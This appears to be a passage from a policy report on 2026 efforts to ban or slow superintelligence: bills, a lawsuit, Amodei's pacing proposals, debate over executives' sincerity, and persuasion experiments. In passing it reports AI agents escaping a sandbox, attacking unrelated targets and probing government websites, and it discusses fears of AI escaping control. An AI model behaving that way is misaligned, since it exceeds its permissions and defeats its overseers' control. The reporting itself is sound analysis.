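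Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should take that gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity".

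Whittaker's objection to the company leaders of 2023 also applies to these employees, who could stop working on AI without a law. But an engineer who resigns does not stop competitors, while the bill would bind every company in the country. Employees also take a risk when they publicly support a ban on their employers' most ambitious projects, and someone who only wanted to promote the product would have no reason to do that.

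### Prospects in Congress

Fortune thought the bill was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress and had not agreed even on milder rules. The day before the bill was introduced, Trump had told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". According to Common Dreams, on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two representatives introduced a much smaller proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would produce voluntary guidelines.

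Some people who shared Sanders's concern also withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Casar said that others, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

Democrats won back control of Congress in November. Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump could veto it. Casar now wants to start with a narrower bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He thought some Republicans might support it.

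Ro Khanna, another Democrat, had already planned something similar. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Khanna and Casar can both call their proposals a first step, and Casar has published the larger request that it would lead to.

### A lawsuit that quotes the warnings

On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

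They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

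They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. No court had ruled on any of this by 13 November.

The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions biological weapons and cyberattacks, not extinction. But the complaint refers to products "that could kill us all", and its evidence includes statements by the company leaders. Altman predicted in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Amodei estimated a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

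Some critics say the companies don't believe their own warnings, but the plaintiffs treat the warnings as sincere and want the companies to act on them. If the companies' lawyers play the statements down as speculation, they support the people who called them hype, but if they stand by the statements, they have to explain why carrying on is lawful. A company might decide to say less about extinction as a result, which would leave the public worse informed.

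Slowing down is legally risky too. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit accusing four AI companies of an illegal agreement to slow development.

The Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar bill because it preferred something more measured. Seven weeks later, it asked a court to freeze the industry's leading companies. This may be because plaintiffs often ask for more than they expect to get, and because an order against five companies can end sooner than a permanent ban with prison terms. Even so, anyone judging the group's level of alarm from either decision alone would probably have got it wrong.

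### Burnham's proposal

On 30 November Burnham responded to the British campaign. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction, and he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

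The 70 parliamentarians had asked for an international agreement through the G20. Burnham adopted the G20 as the forum but did not adopt the ban they wanted. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Parliament's human rights committee had called for such a law in September, The News International reported in *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026).

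Burnham's warning is serious, but the measures he listed are mostly disclosure and testing, so he could face a version of the insincerity charge. However, the United States and China both belong to the G20, and Trump had told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A prime minister who wants both countries to sign has an obvious reason to leave out a prohibition. Burnham also warned about losing control but did not forecast extinction, so the gap between his warning and his request is smaller than it is for Sobel or Sanders.

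The principle may require more than the measures do. Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. If that is true, a country that promised always to keep control could not build superintelligence until someone learned how. That is close to what the Future of Life Institute had asked for. But a government that took the promise less literally could sign it, publish some incident reports and continue as before.

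### Why ask for a ban on superintelligence alone?

Supporters have three main arguments for a ban in this form. One is that it leaves other AI alone. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and talked about medical breakthroughs. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute, likewise distinguished superintelligence from "controllable AI tools" that could cure diseases. People who use AI at work are more likely to accept a ban on something that doesn't exist yet than on something they use.

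An opponent can reply that the tools and the superintelligence come from the same research, and that the law, like MIRI's treaty, might forbid the most useful medical AI. If so, the ban would give up more than its supporters suggest, though the losses would be future benefits that voters have not yet experienced.

Simplicity is another advantage of a ban. A voter can understand "don't build superintelligence" without knowing what an operation or a safety framework is, and a legislator can repeat it accurately. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal listed many measures, including airstrikes, and critics argued mostly about the airstrikes. The Future of Life Institute avoided that argument by leaving enforcement out of its statement. But a law has to include enforcement, and the Sanders and Casar bill already contains prison terms, charters and a new government department.

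The third argument is that the request matches the severity of the warning. If superintelligence could kill everyone, advocates don't need to explain why they ask governments not to build it, but they would need to explain a request for annual safety reports. This is the best available answer to the charge of insincerity. *Reason* criticizes Sanders for wanting to forbid too much and doesn't accuse him of being insincere about extinction.

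A national ban fits the warning less well than the slogan does, because a superintelligence built abroad would be just as dangerous to Americans or Britons. MIRI wants a treaty for this reason. Both bills would therefore require the government to seek a worldwide ban, but neither could make other governments agree.

### Can a law define superintelligence?

Opponents have a more technical objection, that nobody can write down what the ban would forbid. Supporters of the ban have used several definitions:

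| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
| --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute's statement | AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September | AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so; or AI able to disempower humanity |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 23 September | AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks; or AI able to destroy or disempower humanity |
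| Sobel's bill | AI that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get around human authorities |

These differences in wording can determine whether a model is legal. Suppose officials test a model on 100 kinds of cognitive task, and it beats the average adult at 90 of them, a typical professional at 60 and the best human expert at 30. Under the bill of 23 September, the model is illegal if "human performance" means that of the average adult or a typical professional, but legal if it means that of the best expert. The institute's definition would allow the model. The September summary might well ban it whichever comparison is used, since 30 kinds of task could count as a broad range.

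Sanders and Casar removed the word "match" from their definition, so their ban may no longer cover artificial general intelligence, which only equals people. The change narrowed the ban within three weeks of its announcement, though a system that equals people at everything would probably exceed them at many tasks by working faster.

A definition based on the power to overthrow governments or destroy humanity avoids these comparisons and describes the actual danger. But nobody can safely test for such a power, so a developer can always say that its model doesn't have it. MIRI uses a similar definition but relies on compute limits because there is no safe test.

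Sanders and Casar's bill would also ban precursors to superintelligence. Officials can test whether a model deceives people or helps to design a weapon. But *Reason* points out that the bill covers anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and forbids people to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed traits. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the bill would outlaw models already in use. Its criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

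The sponsors could answer that a press release doesn't determine how a court reads a law, and that automating some research tasks differs from automating the whole process. They also planned for the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so that a company might fix a model instead of destroying it. Some capabilities would be harder to remove than others, since much of what helps a model do AI research is ordinary programming skill, which customers pay for.

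Laws often contain vague words such as "reasonable", and regulators and courts make them more precise over time. The new department could do the same for "superintelligence" by publishing a list of tests. But a vague rule is harder to defend when breaking it can mean 20 years in prison, because American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't give people fair notice of what is forbidden.

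This difficulty may explain why several campaigners have turned to recursive self-improvement. Casar and Khanna want to ban it, Aguirre wants every country to halt it, and the nonprofits' lawsuit lists it first. It is an activity, so an inspector could in principle watch for it, while superintelligence is a level of ability that nobody has reached. But recursive self-improvement is also a matter of degree. *Reason* cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. A ban on recursive self-improvement would be easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, but its supporters could no longer say that it leaves today's AI alone.

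## AI company heads call for a slowdown, September to November 2026

Five days after Sanders and Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. By the end of that week, the heads of the largest American AI companies were calling for slower development. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that a pause was the wrong idea, and Amodei had written as recently as January that slowing AI substantially was untenable. Critics could no longer say that the company heads asked only for paperwork, but they remained suspicious and cited different evidence.

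### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In seven posts on 8 September, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt", according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

He said little about policy. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as writing that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Such a ban would be a pause, but "may" leaves it unclear whether he thought one was necessary. He also objected to a private company deciding alone to start building superintelligence.

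Resigning researchers had given similar warnings before, but this time senior people still at the company agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

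Sceptics pointed out that Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July, and that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post. The timing suggests he had arranged the publicity, as people who resign in protest often do. That doesn't affect whether he was right, and Hubinger's reply doesn't depend on Coxon's experience or motives.

### Amodei's three steps

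On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

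His plan had three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check that a company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
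3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that evaluators at Anthropic would get desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish what they found. For the second step, Amodei wanted the US government to grant a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety. Governments would only have to allow these discussions, not join them.

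Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Unlike a pause, his plan would let a company keep training more capable models, as long as it spent enough time on safety to satisfy the evaluators. He gave no figure for how much this would slow progress.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models of the time couldn't do much by themselves, he said, so studying how they might go wrong would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable answer to people who wanted the pause for alignment research, but a weaker one to the Future of Life Institute, which wanted the six months partly for writing shared safety protocols that outsiders would audit. That proposal is fairly similar to Amodei's own first two steps in 2026.

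Amodei thought that if pacing gained even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, it could greatly reduce the risk. But he also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led Chinese ones (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He later put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By his own estimates, the first two steps could gain a year at best, and gaining two would require either an agreement with China or export controls that widened the lead.

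### Altman, Musk and the United Nations

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, posted "Dario is right" within an hour. Altman agreed at half past twelve that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that evening that the essay pointed in the right direction.

Only Altman promised anything, saying that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access as Anthropic. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have a cost, but thought it was worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. Someone can want to maintain public confidence without expecting extinction, so this reason is weaker evidence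 of what he fears than Amodei's was.

Altman attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the heads of both companies had described alarming scenarios in speeches there and in essays and posts. They wanted governments to regulate the most capable models and independent testers to check them before release, which is closer to Amodei's June proposal than to a slowdown.

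Trump and Xi Jinping made a small start on Amodei's third step in the same week. They agreed to share information about AI dangers, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### The November principles

Anthropic went public in November. On the 30th, less than two weeks later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he outlined a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

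- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses a frontier model when it starts training it and when it starts using it internally, as well as at release. It also discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed testers must test models, with the power to block internal training as well as release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires the access that Anthropic had already promised.
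- **A speed limit.** A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing.** Above set levels of capability, a company can't train or deploy a model unless safety and security have improved to match.

This is a far larger request than the disclosure laws he supported in 2025 or his June proposal, which was mainly about release. The last principle resembles a responsible scaling policy that a company can't rewrite. It could produce a pause, but only for a company whose safety work had fallen behind. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can make it safe.

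| Request | What developers would stop | What they could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Use and sell existing models |
| Coxon, 8 September | Possibly all work on making models more capable, for a time | Use existing models |
| Amodei, 12 September, with Altman's support | Advancing faster than agreed limits | Train more capable models, more slowly |
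| Amodei, 30 November | Training or deploying models whose safety has fallen behind, and using a new model on its successor for 60 to 90 days | Train and release models that pass |

Anthropic immediately adopted its own speed limit, a wait of 14 days rather than the recommended 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei replied that the company might lengthen it, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

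To illustrate with invented numbers how much the difference matters, suppose a new model does research twice as fast as the one before it, and the company keeps using the older model during the wait. After 14 days, researchers have done what the new model could have done in seven, so they finish a week late.

| Waiting period | Days to build the next model, if it would otherwise take 120 | Days, if it would otherwise take 30 |
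| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 120 | 30 |
| 14 days | 127 | 37 |
| 60 days | 150 | 60 |
| 90 days | 165 | 60 |

In the last column, the older model finishes the job alone in 60 days, so a longer wait makes no difference. A 14-day wait hardly slows a company that needs four months for each model, but it slows one that needs a month by almost a quarter, and Amodei is mainly worried about development speeding up in this way. The longer wait would delay both companies much more, and he evidently thought Anthropic could wait that long only if the law bound everyone.

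### What did the companies stand to gain?

In the ABC News report in late September, Garance Burke of the Associated Press wrote that the companies could gain political influence before the midterm elections, and money for themselves and their investors from planned stock market listings. Experts and former government evaluators told Burke that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Burke also suggested that the companies had used Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious market leaders when they needed capital.

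The stock market listing explains Anthropic's warnings better than OpenAI's, since Altman had just postponed OpenAI's listing. He might have had commercial reasons to wait, as Burke describes the stock market as jittery. But a company that frightened people in order to sell shares would presumably go ahead with the sale.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Whittaker had made a similar point about company leaders in 2023. Sacks's challenge is a good test because he specified the evidence in advance, and because it doesn't depend on the size of the request. Four days after Amodei's essay, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* criticized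 the companies for not saying which forthcoming models they would delay.

Asking for more also made some of the suspicion worse. Regulatory capture fits a request for licensed testers and a power to stop training, though it was never a good explanation for asking only for disclosure. The antitrust exemption also raises suspicion, because antitrust law usually treats an agreement among competitors to delay their products as a sign of a cartel. Company leaders had always said that competition prevented them from slowing down alone. The exemption would remove that obstacle, so both a sincere advocate of pacing and a would-be cartel could ask for it.

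Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. He has to explain why American companies would want to help their Chinese competitors, and why Amodei would limit the slowdown to the length of America's lead and ask for tighter export controls. The companies could not have answered the accusation by asking for a different policy, because it doesn't depend on what they asked for.

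### Critics who believed Amodei

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is genuinely worried, but not that Altman or Musk is. Karpf argues that Amodei's worry "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Karpf also argues that each part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the government to require of others, and that Anthropic will revise any part that gets in its way.

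Karpf's most detailed criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay Anthropic's evaluators. The company advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one of those jobs, while evaluators earning a similar salary would depend on the industry's money. Karpf thinks the arrangement would look more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron, than like banking supervision.

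Karpf somewhat overstates Amodei's willingness to trust the industry to regulate itself. In September, Amodei already wanted governments to require evaluators, and in November he made them part of a proposed law. A legal requirement would stop a company from dismissing its evaluators at will, but it wouldn't settle who pays them or prevent them from looking for jobs at the companies they inspect.

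Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained instead that the focus on existential risk neglects present dangers, such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. "Once again we're talking about existential risk", she told Burke. Critics made the same accusation of distraction in 2023, and asking for bigger policies doesn't answer it. If anything, a bigger campaign against future dangers takes up more of the public's attention. Some of Amodei's proposals would still help with present problems, including hacking by AI agents, which he and Shoker both treat as serious.

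The digital rights group Fight for the Future published *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), in which its director, Evan Greer, said that people can't trust "these self-interested billionaires" but should believe that the technology is dangerous. Greer wanted Congress to regulate strictly, on the advice of independent experts and affected communities, without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies. On this view, Amodei's sincerity hardly matters, because independent experts can judge the danger and legislators can take his warning seriously even if they reject his remedy.

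### Alexander's reply

In October, Alexander argued that the stories about a corporate plot were "clearly false", and gave three reasons.

The first is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also cites people who gave up jobs at AI companies. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, and later spoke of a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reached human level. Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

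This shows that the companies didn't invent the fear, but a company could still exploit a fear that other people sincerely hold. The argument is therefore weak evidence about any particular executive.

Alexander's second argument is that the individual company leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. As an OpenAI employee in 2017, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could cooperate. An adviser he hired that year proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of AI companies, which would eventually coordinate with an international body. According to the adviser, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how to raise more money.

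Amodei was already worried in 2013, so he can't have invented the worry to promote a company founded in 2021. This is very good evidence that his concern began sincerely. His earlier views also explain part of his remedy, since the coalition of 2017 looks a lot like the second and third steps of 2026. This reasoning doesn't apply equally to every executive. Altman also warned about superhuman AI in 2015, but his requests have varied much more since then.

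Alexander's third argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and events that autumn support him. Sanders used the admissions of "the very people building this technology" to argue for his ban, and the nonprofits suing the companies quoted their leaders' warnings in court. An executive who wanted only a mild regulation that hurt competitors would have been taking a big risk. But people do sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and a company might have expected the publicity to help it more than the lawsuits would hurt it.

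The three arguments are about whether the warning is sincere. They don't explain why the companies chose pacing instead of a halt, or why Anthropic's tests should become the model for everyone's. Karpf could accept Alexander's entire history of Amodei without changing anything in the essay, because a person who has sincerely feared AI for 13 years may still honestly conclude that the safest policy is one his company can accept.

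### Actions that cost something

An executive who calls for a slowdown gives up very little until somebody grants the request. Slowing down costs a company money immediately, so it should be better evidence of sincerity. How much better depends on how likely an insincere company would be to slow down too.

Take a listener who thinks a company 70% likely to be sincere, and use invented numbers again:

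| Action | Chance that a sincere company takes it | Chance that an insincere one does | Listener's new belief in sincerity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invites evaluators it can later dismiss | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Delays its next model for safety | 50% | 10% | 92% |
| The same delay, when it may also have commercial reasons | 50% | 40% | 74% |

The delay is strong evidence only if the listener can rule out other reasons for it.

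OpenAI stopped training twice. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI paused again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. It said it would resume only when confident of having "additional safeguards", and that it expected to need further pauses. Only the second pause could have been a response to Sacks's dare, because the first began weeks before it. Both were real interruptions, but both followed embarrassing incidents, and after the second incident almost any company would have wanted to be seen doing something. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. A company spokesperson cited the pause when Burke asked about motives.

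Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better ways to detect misuse, and began moving more than 100 further technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month gap.

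Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November. Its share price rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have thought the delay very expensive, though one morning's trading can have many causes. Amodei described the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. According to a caption in The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to stop development if it failed to control the risks. Amodei wrote in November that the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but he didn't say what would convince him.

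Embedded evaluators are less burdensome than a delay, and they could help to verify one. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. Anthropic might have preferred to keep that estimate private, given how often its chief executive warns about such acceleration. However, Karpf quotes the critic SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff, is not really independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Publishing one uncomfortable result doesn't show what would happen if METR objected to a model that Anthropic badly wanted to train.

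### Bengio's call to leave

Individual employees can also lose money by leaving. Coxon left before any of his Anthropic equity had vested, and Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. On 8 October, Bengio asked others to leave too, in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Resigning is stronger evidence of alarm than signing a letter, but staying is weak evidence that someone isn't alarmed. Stanciuc describes employees who see the danger and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Hubinger is one of them. He still works at Anthropic, on the problem he says the company has no plan to solve. An alignment researcher may reasonably think that leaving would reduce safety work and little else.

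If everyone who took Bengio's advice was worried about extinction, the people left building AI would on average be less worried. But the departures might still change what companies do. Amodei argues that staff have this kind of influence. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Presumably employees who explain why they are leaving can have a similar effect, including on Anthropic.

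### Do the November principles match the danger?

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports several of the policies. He agrees that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause even when they comply with that law. He also backs the export control bills Amodei wants, and thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

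Mowshowitz objects mainly to the theory behind them. Amodei says people can make the risk very small by building and governing AI well. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and says Amodei has to assert it because Anthropic could not otherwise justify racing to build superintelligence while encouraging competitors to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks that even the standard Anthropic sets for others, the "top" in its "Race to the Top", is "woefully inadequate" for future systems.

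So the principles fit the danger Amodei describes better than the one Mowshowitz sees. Testing, evaluators and a waiting period give companies time to make superintelligence safe, if careful work can do that. But if nobody knows how to make it safe, a company could follow the first four principles perfectly and still build something that kills everyone.

The fifth could be strong enough for either man, depending on how legislators wrote it. It would forbid a company to train a more capable model unless its safety had kept up. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A regulator who believed him and wanted evidence of a solution before allowing the last steps would have to stop Anthropic well short of superintelligence, perhaps for years. But the rule might never stop the company if the regulator accepted steady improvement on its existing tests.

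## Experiments on how the size of a remedy changes belief in the problem

The charge of insincerity and the worry about sounding extreme both depend on predictions about how listeners will react to a request. Advocates have mostly argued about those reactions from experience, such as the endorsements Soares collected for his book or ControlAI's success with British lawmakers. Psychologists and sociologists have run experiments on similar questions, mostly about climate change or mobile phones.

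### Solution aversion

Campbell and Kay tested whether people doubt a problem when they dislike its remedy in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then read about a policy to address the warming. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 55% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy relied on the free market, for example through green technology, but only 22% did when it relied on a carbon tax or other regulation. Democrats' belief did not differ between the policies.

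Liberals reacted similarly in an experiment about crime. Those who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often violent break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The experiments are good evidence that the worry about sounding extreme has a real basis, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Each experiment had between 120 and 188 participants, drawn from both parties. If 30 Republicans read each version of the climate policy, the 33-point gap would have a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 56 points.

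Campbell and Kay also varied the kind of remedy, not its size. Their result implies that people believe an advocate less when they dislike the request, however small it is. An official who dislikes all regulation might start to doubt the extinction warning when its advocates ask for a disclosure rule. Someone who would like AI development to stop has no such reason to doubt a warning that comes with a call for prohibition. There may be many such people, since most adults favoured an immediate pause in the poll on which the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* is based.

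### Radical demands and radical tactics

Eli Tyre found in 2023 that people in AI policy worried that clumsy newcomers might spoil a proposal for everyone else. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested a version of this worry in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about two groups in the same movement. Everyone read the same description of one, a moderate group, while the researchers separately varied the demands and the tactics of the other.

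| | Moderate version | Radical version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animal rights: demand | Better conditions on factory farms, and less meat | An end to all use of animal products |
| Animal rights: tactics | Peaceful marches and teach-ins | Blocking traffic, dousing meat trucks in blood, sometimes advocating violence |
| Climate: demand | Phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years | End all use of fossil fuels within a year |
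| Climate: tactics | Peaceful marches and teach-ins | Damaging company property, throwing stones at employees' cars |

Radical tactics by one group slightly raised support for the moderate group, by about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary from person to person) in each experiment. Radical demands had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group, but they greatly reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, average support for that group was 4.46 with the moderate demand and 2.53 with the radical one. Radical tactics lowered its support by only about half as much.

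These results suggest that MIRI's proposed treaty does little harm to the public's view of people who ask for disclosure rules. They also don't support the hope that a very large request makes a smaller one look reasonable. MIRI would probably lose support because of its demand. The findings about violent tactics don't apply to Yudkowsky, because governments would carry out the airstrikes in his proposal, which makes them part of the demand rather than a tactic.

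Simpson and colleagues point out that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes the moderate group look milder by contrast. They also warn that opponents might convince the public that the two groups are really one group. The experiments measured support for the groups and their causes, so they can't show whether a radical demand makes people doubt the problem itself.

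### Precautions as a sign of danger

A danger may also seem more real once the authorities take precautions against it. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, gave 246 people at an Austrian university a short text about "electrosmog", the radiation from mobile phones and their masts. Everyone read that an international commission considered existing limits adequate to protect the public. Most also read about one of three precautions: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from places such as schools and hospitals, or applying limits ten times stricter, as Switzerland does where people spend long periods.

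People who read about a precaution felt more threatened, and it hardly mattered which precaution. The effect was small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. In a second experiment, with 84 people, the precaution was to let residents help decide where masts should go. Reading about this didn't significantly change how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust in health protection.

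If people respond the same way to AI policy, even a disclosure rule could make them take the danger more seriously, which would count against the view that small requests undermine the warning. However, the charge of insincerity rests on the difference between a small remedy and a large one, and Wiedemann and Schütz mainly compared a precaution with none. With about 60 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest difference between the precautions, and none of the texts proposed anything as drastic as taking the masts down.

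Most later studies found the same effect. Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues (2018), in *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, list several that confirm it and two exceptions. In one exception, brochures about radiation tended to raise concern whether or not they mentioned precautions. The other, which sampled the general Australian population, found only weak signs of the effect.

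*RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 2,169 people in Germany and Greece. Simple advice on reducing one's own exposure did not make people significantly more worried or less trusting. It only made them rate phones as more dangerous for someone who took no precautions, raising the average from 3.90 to 4.26 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that people may find advice they can follow themselves reassuring, whereas official limits leave them feeling dependent on other people's decisions. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the older results are the better guide to AI, because a law on frontier models is an official measure that ordinary people can't carry out.

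### Advocates who ignore their own advice

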